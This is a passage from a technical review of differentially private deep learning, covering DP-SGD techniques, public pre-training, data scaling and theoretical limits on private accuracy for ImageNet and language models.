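Averaging the copies' gradients also preserves more of the useful gradient after clipping. Suppose each copy's gradient has a shared, useful part of length 1 and an unrelated random part of length 3, and C = 1. A single copy's gradient has length √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, so clipping shrinks the shared part to 0.32. Averaging 16 copies leaves the shared part at 1 and reduces the random part to 3/√16 = 0.75. The average has length 1.25, so clipping shrinks the shared part only to 0.8, which is 2.5 times as long as with a single copy, with no more noise added.

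With the smaller WRN-16-4, accuracy kept rising as the number of copies went from 2 to 32, at a matching cost in computation.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final model. Every update adds new noise to the weights, and averaging cancels some of it. Lowering the learning rate towards the end has a similar effect in ordinary training, but De and colleagues saw no benefit from this in private training.

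They did not repeat this step-by-step test on ImageNet. Small-batch simulations by Sander and colleagues suggest that altered copies and weight averaging help less there.

### Filtering out noise over time

DP-SGD adds new noise at every update, while the gradient changes slowly because each update moves the weights only a little. Averaging recent noisy gradients therefore keeps most of the signal and cancels part of the noise.

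Momentum is the simplest way to do this. In a common version, the optimiser computes

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

where g is the newest noisy gradient, and updates the weights with m instead of g. The noise in m has 1/19 of the variance of the noise in g, so it is about 4.4 times shorter.

Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *DOPPLER*, extend this idea with a low-pass filter, a tool from signal processing that keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones. Their filter combines several past gradients and several of its own past outputs:

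mₜ = −Σ aₖmₜ₋ₖ + Σ bₖgₜ₋ₖ

Momentum is a special case of the filter, with a₁ = −0.9 and b₀ = 0.1. The filter works best when it weights each old gradient by how closely that gradient matches the current one. These similarities are unknown before training and can change during it, so Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficients by experiment. Each extra term in the filter also requires storing another vector the size of the model.

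In gradients recorded from a ResNet-50 over 4,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the signal was concentrated in slow changes, consistent with the method's assumption. The filter raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points in tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and language tasks, but the tests did not include ImageNet.

Filtering makes individual updates less noisy, which can allow larger steps, but at a fixed learning rate it does not reduce the total noise added over a long run. In the momentum example, each draw of noise enters the next update with weight 0.1, the one after with 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. These weights add up to 1, so all of the noise eventually reaches the model. This may be why De and colleagues could do well without momentum.

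Averaging also mixes in old gradients, which are out of date because the weights have moved since. *DiSK* corrects for this with a Kalman filter, a method from control engineering that predicts how a quantity has changed and then adjusts the prediction using a noisy measurement. If d is the last change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the two stages are

prediction = old estimate + Hd

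new estimate = prediction + κ · (noisy gradient − prediction)

A full Kalman filter would store a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, or 625 trillion entries for ResNet-50. *DiSK* replaces this matrix with a single constant, κ. It estimates Hd by comparing each example's gradient at the current weights, w, with its gradient a little further on, at w + γd. It combines the two gradients and clips the result, so each example still contributes at most C and the method needs no extra noise. The second gradient can double the computation.

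The settings listed for ImageNet, κ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, weight the look-ahead gradient at 86% and the current gradient at 14%. They reduce the norm of the noise in each update by only about 27%. Without noise or clipping, these settings are close to Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard form of momentum that also computes gradients ahead of the current weights. *DiSK* did better than the low-pass filter on CIFAR-10, and the paper suggests that looking ahead may matter more than averaging. So part of the gain may come from faster learning rather than from removing noise.

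On ImageNet, *DiSK* improved the accuracy of De and colleagues' method by 3.3 percentage points, using up to twice the computation. Its gains on smaller datasets depend heavily on which baseline it is compared with. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, it raised accuracy from 21% to 42%, but an earlier method had already reached 40.6%.

### Making Adam work with noise

Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that weights with small gradients still move. Added noise disrupts this scaling. In the ImageNet run by De and colleagues, the noise on each weight's gradient had a standard deviation of 0.00015. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.00001 and 0.0001. Without noise, Adam would divide each gradient by its own size and move both weights equally. With noise, it divides them by about 0.00015 and 0.00018, so it scales the two gradients almost equally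 and loses most of its advantage.

The optimiser DP-MicroAdam (Hudişteanu et al.) changes only about 1% of the weights at each update, choosing those with the largest entries in the noisy gradient. It saves the rest of the gradient and adds it to the next one. If a weight's gradient keeps pointing the same way, the saved amount grows until the optimiser selects that weight, while the noise partly cancels out. These steps only post-process the noisy gradient, so they use no extra privacy budget.

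On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, DP-MicroAdam reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for a plain private Adam and 71.0% for DP-SGD. It needs many updates because each one changes few weights. With σ = 3, which allows relatively few updates, it scored 65.3%, below DP-SGD's 70.6%. With σ = 5, which allows more, it scored 71.4% and DP-SGD scored 68.4%.

On ImageNet, Hudişteanu and colleagues scored 5.7 points higher than De and colleagues, but they don't report running DP-SGD on their own network, so it is unknown how much of that lead came from their optimiser. The optimiser beat DP-SGD by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its contribution on ImageNet could be small. Their run used weight averaging but avoided the heavy computation of training on multiple altered copies of each image.

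Orthogonalising the noisy gradient added 2.7 points on ImageNet at ε = 8, similar to the gain from *DiSK*. Neither result used all the settings behind the 39.2% record, so it is unclear whether either method would raise it.

### Starting from public images

Public pre-training has a much larger effect. The networks in the table all trained privately on ImageNet, some after training without privacy on other images. JFT-300M and JFT-4B are Google's internal collections of 300 million and 4 billion labelled images.

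| Network | Pre-training data | ε | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 10 | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 (1.8 million images) | 10 | 47.9% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | none | 8 | 39.2% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | JFT-300M | 8 | 75.4% |
| NF-ResNet-200 | JFT-300M | 8 | 81.3% |
| NF-ResNet-200 | JFT-4B | 8 | 82.2% |
| NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 8 | 86.7% |

The ResNet-18 results come from Kurakin and colleagues, and the pre-trained results below them come from De and colleagues. For the same network and ε, pre-training on Places365 added 27 points and pre-training on JFT-300M added 36. The privately fine-tuned NF-ResNet-50 matches the 75.3% that an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches when trained on ImageNet alone.

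The increase from 47.9% to 86.7% has several causes. JFT-4B has over 2,000 times as many images as Places365, which contains only scenes, and NFNet-F3 is a much stronger network than ResNet-18. The two NF-ResNet-200 rows show the effect of the pre-training data more clearly because they use the same network, and the larger dataset added only 0.9 points there.

Without privacy, fine-tuning the same NFNet-F3 gave 88.5%, so the gap at ε = 8 is 1.8 points. The gap stays fairly small under much stronger privacy. The private model reached 84.4% at ε = 1, 83.8% at ε = 0.5 and 77.6% at ε = 0.1.

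### Why good features make private training easier

The last layer of an image network receives a list of numbers, called features, that describe the image. If pre-training has already produced features that separate cats from dogs, private training only has to learn how to combine them. De and colleagues obtained all their pre-trained ImageNet results above by training only this last layer.

The last layer of a ResNet-50 has about 2 million weights, compared with 25 million in the whole network, so its noise vector is about 3.5 times shorter for the same noise per weight. The layer also needs far fewer updates, so each one can have much less noise. In the extreme case, a single update uses the whole dataset as the batch. At ε = 8, the formula for η then gives an effective noise of about 0.0000006, about 130 times less than in the 39.2% run. With C = 1, the last layer's noise vector would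 have a length of about 0.0008, compared with 0.38 in that run.

*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues, 2022) trained a last layer this way on top of ViT-H/14, a vision transformer pre-trained on JFT-4B. A single update gave 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet for ε between 4 and 10.

One update can be enough because the classifier can be very simple. If the last layer's weights start at zero and training takes one plain gradient step without clipping, the weights for each class become proportional to the sum of the features of its training images, minus a term that is the same for every class. The model then picks the class whose training images look most like the new one. Mehta and colleagues used a different update rule, but their result also depends on features that already group similar images together.

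Private accuracy depends heavily on starting the last layer's weights at zero. When Mehta and colleagues used ordinary random starting weights instead, accuracy fell from 81.0% to the level of guessing. After one step from zero, the learning rate scales all the class scores equally, so it can be very small without changing which class scores highest. After a small step from random weights, the initial random scores still determine the prediction.

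Features can help even when they aren't learned from data. De and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 networks with a 2021 method by Tramèr and Boneh that trains a linear classifier on features from a fixed mathematical formula. At ε = 1, the formula-based method reached 60.3% accuracy, while their WRN-40-4 reached 56.4%. At ε = 3, WRN-40-4 was ahead, 70.7% to 69.3%. The fixed features limit the formula-based method to about 71% even without privacy.

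A similar trade-off appears in fine-tuning. De and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it privately on CIFAR-100. At ε = 1, training only the last layer gave 70.3% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for training the whole network. At ε = 8, training the whole network was better, with 81.8% accuracy compared with 77.6%. Relying on the existing features is safer when the privacy budget is strict, but a looser budget leaves room to improve them.

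### LAMB and the shortage of updates

The choice of optimiser can matter much more in fine-tuning than it has in training from scratch. Mehta and colleagues pre-trained a large ResNet on JFT-300M, then trained its last layer privately at ε = 10. They report that, at a batch size of 1,048,576, switching the optimiser from momentum to LAMB raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.8%.

LAMB begins with an update u from Adam and then rescales it separately for each layer, so that the change in the layer's weights w is

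λ · (‖w‖/‖u‖) · u

LAMB takes larger steps in layers with larger weights. Researchers designed it for non-private training with very large batches, where a run makes few updates and each must make more progress. Ten epochs of ImageNet with batches of about a million images give only 12 updates.

The 20-point gain from replacing momentum with LAMB has little to do with privacy. The same change at the same batch size, without clipping or noise, raised accuracy by 26.6 points, from 46.1% to 72.7%. The gain was smaller with the better features of ViT-H/14 pre-trained on JFT-4B, where LAMB and a private Adam both scored 81.0% and momentum scored 77.2%. Training from scratch takes thousands of updates and has to change every layer, so the 20-point gain is a poor guide to how LAMB would perform there.

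These experiments also allow a rough division of the gap that remains after pre-training. The table shows accuracies for the last layer alone.

| Network and pre-training data | No privacy, batches of 512 | No privacy, batches of 1,048,576 | ε = 10, batches of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50x4, JFT-300M | 82.9% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| ViT-L/16, JFT-300M | 84.8% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| ViT-H/14, JFT-300M | 86.2% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
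| ViT-H/14, JFT-4B | 86.9% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

About three quarters of the difference between the first and last columns comes from using larger batches and fewer updates, before any clipping or noise. For ViT-H/14 with JFT-4B, that change lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, and clipping and noise lower it by another 1.5. The 86.7% result from De and colleagues fits this pattern. They used batches of 262,144 and made 1,000 updates instead of about 12, and their gap to non-private training was only 1.8 points, though they also used a different network.

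### What the small gap reveals

Once a network has good features from pre-training, DP-SGD can evidently train an accurate classifier on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes. Training from scratch uses the same images and classes, so most of the 36-point gap there must arise while the network is learning its features.

Pre-training reduces the number of updates, the number of trainable weights and the noise in each update, but it also supplies information from millions or billions of extra images, so noise may not be the only cause of the gap. Separating these effects would require an experiment that changes only one of them.

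The 1.8-point gap also reflects an easier task. When De and colleagues fine-tuned a network on Places365 after pre-training it on JFT-300M, privacy lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 54.4% when they trained only the last layer, and from 57.0% to 55.1% when they trained the whole network. The gap was much smaller when the pre-trained features stayed fixed and there was little left to learn.

### Is the public data really public?

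Differential privacy in these experiments covers only the images used for fine-tuning, so it does not protect people whose photographs are in the pre-training data.

Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini argue in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022) that data from the web can be sensitive even if anyone can download it, so calling a model "private" after it has trained on such data may mislead people. They also argue that the standard benchmarks overlap too much with the pre-training data to show how well public pre-training would work for truly private data.

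The first objection is hard to answer with a better algorithm. De and colleagues warn that pre-training can add privacy risks if the pre-training data is sensitive. Outsiders cannot download JFT, so it is not public in the everyday sense. These studies use it to stand in for data that an organisation could use without privacy concerns.

If a photograph is in both ImageNet and JFT, the privacy guarantee fails for that photograph, because the network has already seen it without protection. De and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues removed copies of ImageNet images from JFT to prevent this. In an early version of their work, De and colleagues mistakenly removed only copies of the validation images. When they repeated the experiments with copies of the training images removed as well, several results improved, so duplicates don't seem to explain the high accuracy. The improvement may have come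 from the clean-up also removing low-quality pictures.

Removing duplicate images still leaves overlap in subject matter. JFT-300M has about 18,000 classes, which probably include close counterparts to many of ImageNet's everyday objects. A network can then learn most of what it needs about dogs or teapots before private training begins. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan may have no collection of similar images for pretraining.

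In *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) limited public images to about 10% of the data and reached 41.5% on ImageNet-21k at ε = 8. This figure can't be compared directly with the 39.2% on standard ImageNet, because ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 classes rather than 1,000. The result suggests that a modest amount of public data can be enough for the early stage of training, when noise does the most damage, but the method still needs public images relevant to the task.

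The remaining gap varies even between datasets of ordinary photographs. Hudişteanu and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it privately at ε = 8. Its accuracy was 1.4 points below the non-private result on CIFAR-10 (97.1% against 98.5%) and 6.9 points below on CIFAR-100 (83.6% against 90.5%).

Medical images are a harder test because they look so unlike web photographs. In the retinal results of Mokhtari and colleagues, the best non-private system with public pre-training scored more than 30 AUC points higher than a network trained from scratch, while privacy lowered the from-scratch network's AUC by only about four points. Pre-training can therefore matter far more than privacy on such a task. How much of that advantage remains after private fine-tuning will depend on how well the public features suit the scans, since a strict privacy budget limits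 how much fine-tuning can correct them.

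## How much does more private data help?

More private data helps a lot if the batch size grows with it. With more examples, the same ε allows less noise in each update, but getting the full benefit requires a larger batch. Private training on 233 million images has produced much better image features than private training on ImageNet. Those features still score about 7 to 14 points lower than features from non-private training on similar data.

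### Less noise for the same ε

Take the ImageNet run with 1.28 million images, batches of 16,384, σ = 2.5 and 72,000 steps, which has an ε of about 8. Suppose the dataset had twice as many images and nothing else changed. Each image would enter a batch half as often, so q would fall from 1.28% to 0.64% and η from 0.97 to 0.485. The formula for ε then gives

ε ≈ 0.24 + 2 × 0.485 × 3.75 ≈ 3.9

The noise and the amount of computation stay the same, so the extra images halve ε at no cost in accuracy.

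A researcher who accepts ε = 8 can reduce the noise instead. Doubling the batch to 32,768 restores q and ε to their earlier values and lowers the effective noise from 0.00015 to 0.000076. Each update then processes twice as many images, which doubles the run's computation. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the original batch size and noise and make four times as many updates.

Lowering σ avoids the extra computation, but σ soon reaches the privacy wall. The table shows how far σ can fall at ε = 8 and 72,000 steps, as calculated with Rényi differential privacy.

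| Images | σ with batches of 16,384 | Effective noise with batches of 16,384 | Effective noise if the batch grows with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 2.5 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| 2.56 million | 1.4 | 0.000085 | 0.000076 |
| 5.12 million | 0.88 | 0.000054 | 0.000038 |
| 12.8 million | 0.62 | 0.000038 | 0.000015 |

The first doubling of the private dataset reduces the noise almost as much with the same batch size as with a larger one, because σ starts slightly above the wall. With ten times as many images, the noise falls to a quarter if the batch size stays the same and to a tenth if it grows.

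McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated how much the effective noise falls if the dataset, the batch size or ε doubles. Increasing any one alone soon brings little benefit, but increasing data and batch size together keeps reducing the noise at a steady rate. The calculation uses only privacy accounting, so the results apply to images as much as to text.

N is the number of units the privacy guarantee protects. McKenna and colleagues count people, each of whom contributes one piece of text. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of private training on chest X-rays, protects each X-ray and points out that one patient can contribute several. A hospital that wants to protect patients would have to count patients, so more scans of the same patients would not increase N. The altered copies of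 each image used in ImageNet runs do not increase N either.

### Changing only the number of images

Sander and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training WRN-16-4 on subsets of CIFAR-10, using batches of 4,096, σ = 3 and 2,500 steps in every run. Increasing the dataset from 5,000 images to the full 50,000 raised accuracy from 59.9% to 74.0% and lowered ε from 150 to 7.1. Most of the accuracy gain came from the increase to 25,000 images, which gave 71.1%. Accuracy with 40,000 images was 72.9%.

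The 14-point gain probably came from more varied images, which would also help non-private training. Less noise can't explain it, because the effective noise and the number of updates were the same in every run. Training made about 2,000 passes over the smallest dataset and about 200 over the full one.

The test therefore understates the benefit of more data at a fixed ε. Training on 5,000 images for 2,500 steps at an ε of about 7 would require roughly ten times as much effective noise as training on 50,000, and accuracy would be well below 59.9%.

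Sander and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with batches of 16,384, σ = 2.5 and 72,000 steps. Going from 0.6 million to 1.2 million images lowered ε from 18 to 8 but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. A low-compute simulation with batches of 256 had predicted a gain of 1.5 points.

The gain may be this small because private networks learn too little from the images they already have, as De and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, so more varied images add little. A larger ImageNet would help mainly by allowing less noise, but this test held the noise fixed.

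### Ten times more data, or better training

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) gives an early estimate of how much data private training needs. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, a network trained on raw pixels reached 59.2% accuracy, ten points less than a small network trained on fixed, formula-based features. Tramèr and Boneh asked how many more images the first network would need to match the second.

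One experiment expanded CIFAR-10 with up to 500,000 similar images from Tiny Images, labelled by a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. ε was kept at 3, and the learning rate and training length were tuned for each dataset size. The network needed about ten times as much private data to beat the fixed features. Larger datasets did best with longer training and higher learning rates, because the extra images allowed more updates within the privacy budget.

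The estimate may be too high, since every run used batches of 8,192. The longest run on 550,000 images had about 730 updates, for which the formula for η gives a σ of only about 0.75. This is well below the wall, so larger batches would have reduced the noise further.

De and colleagues later beat the fixed features at ε = 3 with a deeper network and better training, using no extra images. The tenfold figure therefore applies to one small network in 2020 and is not a general requirement of private training.

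### How many images would ImageNet need?

The noise experiments by Kurakin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much more private data would help on ImageNet. In their runs of 12,500 updates, ResNet-18 reached 45.7% accuracy at an effective noise of 0.000027 and 55.4% at 0.0000027, compared with 58.7% without clipping or noise. With enough images and large enough batches, training at either noise level would satisfy ε = 8.

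By the formula for η, at ε = 8 and 12,500 updates, the higher noise level requires about 3 million images and batches of 74,000. The lower one requires about 30 million images and batches of 740,000. So with about 24 times as many images as ImageNet has, a private ResNet-18 could come within three or four points of ordinary training with the same number of updates. That run would process about 9 billion image copies, roughly twice as many as the record run.

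This is a low target, because ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 70.8% after 90 epochs, or about 112,600 updates. Keeping the noise at the lower level for that many updates would take about 90 million images and 18 times the computation of the record run. Clipping also seems to reduce accuracy more in longer runs, so some of the gap would probably remain.

The estimate assumes that accuracy depends only on the effective noise and the number of updates. It leaves out the benefit of more varied images, which would help both private and non-private training. It also leaves out the harm that very large batches can do even when the noise level stays the same, though Kurakin and colleagues saw little of this harm at the lower noise level.

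### Three very large runs

Nobody has trained privately on 30 million labelled ImageNet-style photographs, but researchers have trained privately on much larger datasets of other kinds. In *ViP*, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on 233 million pictures from the web. Sander, Yu and colleagues trained DP-Cap, a captioning model, on about the same number. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion weights, trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

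| Model | Private training data | Batch size | ε | Test | Private | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP | 233 million images | 98,304 | 8 | ImageNet, classifier on fixed features | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| DP-Cap | 233 million images with captions | 1.3 million | 8 | ImageNet, classifier on fixed features | 63.4% | 77.5% |
| VaultGemma | about 13 billion text sequences | 517,989 | 2 | Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% |

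The ImageNet accuracies in this table are not comparable with the 39.2% record because they come from classifiers trained without privacy on the models' features and ImageNet's labels. The privacy guarantee, ε, covers only the web images. A classifier trained the same way on the record-holding network's features reaches 49.0%.

### ViP

ViP is a masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of each image and learns to fill in the missing parts. Training this way needs no labels, so Yu and colleagues could use far more images than any labelled collection has. The method also suits DP-SGD, because the loss for each image depends on that image alone. Many other methods that learn from unlabelled images compare images within a batch, so DP-SGD can't clip each image's gradient separately.

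Yu and colleagues first trained the network without privacy on about a million computer-generated textures, which contain no personal information. They then trained it privately on real images, varying the number of images and the batch size while keeping ε at 8.

| Real images | Batch size | σ | Effective noise | Accuracy with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (textures only) | | | | 49.8% |
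| 2 million | 98,304 | 2.50 | 0.000025 | 52.6% |
| 23 million | 98,304 | 0.66 | 0.0000067 | 53.7% |
| 233 million | 98,304 | 0.48 | 0.0000049 | 55.7% |
| 233 million | 32,768 | 0.45 | 0.000014 | 53.0% |
| 233 million | 8,192 | 0.41 | 0.000050 | 43.9% |

Training on a hundred times as many images added only 3.1 points. The batch size stayed the same, so the noise fell by a factor of five rather than a hundred. Making the batch 12 times larger, with all 233 million images and the same total computation, added 11.8 points. In the run with the smallest batch, private training left the features worse than they were at the start.

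Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned ViP privately on ImageNet at ε = 8, so that the guarantee covered both ImageNet and the web images. It reached 50.3% accuracy, about 11 points above the record for private training from scratch. But the network trained only on textures reached 48.9% after the same private fine-tuning, so the 233 million photographs added 1.4 points. The rest came from the textures, the different type of network and other changes in training.

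Pretraining on artificial images produced one of the more surprising results on private ImageNet training, because it needs no photographs beyond ImageNet itself. It doesn't count as training from scratch, since the network no longer starts from random weights. The result suggests that a private network wastes much of its privacy budget on learning simple visual patterns that it could learn from artificial images.

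### DP-Cap

Sander, Yu and colleagues expected captioning to work better than filling in missing pixels because a caption summarises what matters in an image and leaves out details such as the background. They also started from a network trained on artificial textures. Without that starting point, accuracy was more than 24 points lower, at most about 40%, even with the 233 million private examples.

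They then reduced the dataset and the batch size together, keeping σ at 0.728 and the number of updates at 5,708. The accuracies below are lower than those in the tables above because the classifiers were trained on only ten labelled images per ImageNet class.

| Image–caption pairs | Batch size | ε | Accuracy, ten labelled images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million | 13,000 | 8 | 8.1% |
| 23 million | 130,000 | 8 | 13.3% |
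| 233 million | 1.3 million | 8 | 31.8% |
| 233 million | 1.3 million | 1 | 19.9% |
| 233 million | 40,960 | no privacy | 57.9% |

This is the best evidence that scale helps private image training. The first tenfold increase added 5 points and the second added more than 18, so the returns were still growing at the largest size. The model trained on all the data at ε = 1 also did better than the one trained on a tenth of the data at ε = 8, so a large enough dataset can improve both privacy and accuracy.

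The experiment does not isolate the effect of more data, because each tenfold increase in data also meant a tenth of the noise and ten times the computation. Training the largest version of DP-Cap, which has 407 million weights, took 13 days on 128 GPUs, even after Sander, Yu and colleagues made their code nearly five times faster. This version reached 65.8% accuracy with a classifier trained on all of ImageNet.

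The gap to non-private training also depends on the task. DP-Cap scored 86.6% at recognising the correct word order in a caption, close to the non-private captioner's 87.0%. But at classifying ImageNet images without any labelled examples, it scored 7.8%, compared with 25.2% for the non-private captioner.

### Scaling laws for language models

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. To find them for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels. They fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of updates and effective noise, then used a privacy accountant to work out which combinations each dataset and privacy budget would allow.

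More computation keeps reducing the loss in ordinary training, even at very large scales, but in private training it stops helping at a point that depends on ε and the number of people in the data, N. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point is about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and a model of 114 million weights. Reducing the loss further requires data from more people or a larger ε.

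With 10²² training operations, the best model size is also much smaller with privacy, at about 100 million weights instead of 10 billion. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model well with privacy could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They cite an estimate that about 2 billion examples would be enough to train a model of about 20 billion weights without privacy.

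These predictions rest on two assumptions that fit ImageNet badly. The first is that batch size matters only through the effective noise, which held only approximately in the paper's own tests. The second is that the model rarely trains on the same text twice. Each of the paper's runs used less than one pass through the data, while the record ImageNet run used 460. The paper's curves therefore show how N affects the noise, but not how much a network gains from training on new examples instead of repeated ones.

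### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of these laws to train VaultGemma, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Training ran for 100,000 updates on the same mixture of text as the earlier Gemma 2 models. Google found no memorised passages when it tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text, while every non-private Gemma model it tested had memorised some.

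The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appear in the data up to seven times, so the protection for a whole document or its author can be weaker than ε = 2.

VaultGemma lags well behind Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0%. On trivia questions, they scored 11.2% and 39.8%. VaultGemma's developers compare it with GPT-2, an older non-private model with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 47.9% on HellaSwag and 6.0% on trivia. They conclude that private training is about five years behind non-private training.

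These models differ in more than privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that VaultGemma has no exactly matched non-private counterpart. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but was trained on a different mixture of text, and the Gemma 2 model that shares VaultGemma's mixture has twice as many weights. Papers from 2026 do not appear to report a larger language model trained privately from scratch.

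VaultGemma seems to have been limited by computation rather than data. Its σ was 0.61, far below the wall. For its settings and about 13 billion sequences, the formula gives an ε of only about 0.14, while the true guarantee is 2. With the same data and number of updates, training at ε = 2 could have used about 14 times less noise, but this would have required batches of about 23 million sequences and 45 times the computation. Adding more text without larger batches would have helped little.

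### Does scale close the gap?

The large runs show that private models improve with scale, but they don't show that private models catch up with non-private ones. Non-private models also improve with more data, so measuring the gap at different scales requires training both kinds of model at each dataset size. Sander, Yu and colleagues trained their non-private captioner only on the full dataset, so it is unknown how much worse it would have done with 2.3 million pairs.

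A better training method can even widen the gap between private and non-private accuracy. Sander, Yu and colleagues retrained ViP on a cleaned version of its dataset and got 56.5%, six points below a non-private masked autoencoder trained on the same images. Training the models to caption images instead raised private accuracy by 7 points and non-private accuracy by 15, so the gap grew to 14. The private captioner still beat the non-private autoencoder, so captioning makes private models more useful even though privacy still lowers their accuracy.

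Noise may no longer be the main problem at this scale. With a batch of 1.3 million and C = 1, the noise on the 86.6 million weights of DP-Cap's image encoder has a length of about 0.005, compared with 0.38 in the ImageNet record. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) likewise says that with extremely large batches, the noise becomes small relative to the signal and training follows the rules for clipping without noise. Neither more data nor larger batches remove clipping bias.

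The number of updates may also matter. The non-private captioner made 60,000 updates and the private one made 5,708, although the private run processed three times as many examples. A non-private run with DP-Cap's batch size and number of updates would show how much of the 14-point gap comes from the smaller number of updates.

The results for text may also overstate how much more data would help image classification. Language models can draw on trillions of tokens and learn from each one without labels. ImageNet classifiers lose more accuracy from large batches than DP-Cap did. If they kept losing about 1.4 points with each doubling of the batch size, up to batches of 740,000, this would cancel part of the benefit of 30 million images.

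ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are part of the benchmark's definition, so training a private model on 30 million photographs would amount to a different benchmark. Dataset size is also a constraint wherever private data is scarce. Tramèr and Boneh point out that collecting ten times more data may be realistic for language models on mobile phones, but much less so in healthcare.

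## Must some gap remain?

Nobody has proved that private training on ImageNet must stay far behind non-private training. The known lower bounds apply to worst-case datasets, or to noise multipliers well below those in the best runs. Privacy limits what a model can learn from a single unusual photograph, but measurements on ImageNet suggest that this accounts for only a few points of the 36-point accuracy gap.

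### A lower bound for convex problems

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that on some datasets every private training method must fall short of the best model. For convex losses, the shortfall in the average training loss is at least a constant times

G · D · min(1, √p/(εN))

Here p is the number of weights, N is the number of examples, G is the greatest possible length of one example's gradient, and D is the diameter of the region in which the weights must lie. The formula takes a minimum because the shortfall can never exceed GD.

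The proof uses a simple problem in which each example is a list of p yes-or-no answers, scaled to length 1, and the model has to find the direction of the sum of the examples. Hiding one person's answers takes noise of about 1/ε on each coordinate, so the noise vector is about √p/ε long. If the sum is no longer than that, the noise obscures its direction. Earlier results on releasing averages of this kind imply that no private method can do much better.

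Bassily and colleagues also found a form of noisy gradient descent that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm would help little on the hardest convex problems.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 8, √p is 5,000 and εN is about 10 million, so the ratio is about 0.0005. This ratio must be multiplied by G and D, and nobody knows the right D for a deep network. If G is 1, a diameter of 100 gives a shortfall of 0.05, while a diameter of 10,000 gives 5, which is large given that a model guessing at random among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. The unknown constant adds more uncertainty.

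Even a precise value of the bound wouldn't be enough to determine whether a gap must remain on ImageNet. The bound describes the worst dataset, and photographs may be far easier. Li and colleagues showed that the dependence on p, the number of parameters, can disappear when most of the gradient lies in a few directions. The bound is also for convex problems, but training a deep network isn't convex, and it concerns loss rather than accuracy. It shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so it doesn't rule out closing the gap with more data.

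### A floor for the noise multiplier

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, January 2026) examines how small σ can be before an attacker can easily detect one example. It assumes a very well-informed attacker, who sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients in each batch. Subtracting that sum leaves either noise alone or noise plus the target's gradient.

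The analysis covers one epoch of M updates with shuffled data, so the target appears in exactly one batch. It also assumes that the target's gradient has the full length C. After rescaling, the attacker has M random numbers. These all come from a standard normal distribution, except that if the target was in the data, one of them has 1/σ added to it. The attacker doesn't know which one.

A simple attack looks only at the largest number. The largest of M standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln M) on average, so a shift bigger than that tends to stand out. This leads to the theorem. Either

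σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or the attacker's detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at least

½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

With batches of 256, an epoch of ImageNet has about 5,000 updates. The floor for σ is then 0.24, and below it the attacker's advantage is at least 45 percentage points. Under Poisson sampling, the target has about a 37% chance of not being sampled during the epoch, which reduces the guaranteed advantage to about 29 points. The floor also applies to longer runs, because an attacker can ignore all but one epoch.

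The best ImageNet runs are far above this floor. With batches of 32,768, the floor is about 0.37, and the record run used a σ of 2.5. The privacy wall already keeps σ well above the floor. The theorem also directly constrains ε only mildly, since a run below the floor must have an ε of at least about 1, which doesn't conflict with a target of 8.

Ertan and van Dijk conclude that larger datasets cannot remove the bottleneck, because the floor is 0.24 for ImageNet and still 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images. But they keep the batch size at 256 in both cases. If the batch grows with the dataset, M and the floor stay the same while the effective noise keeps falling.

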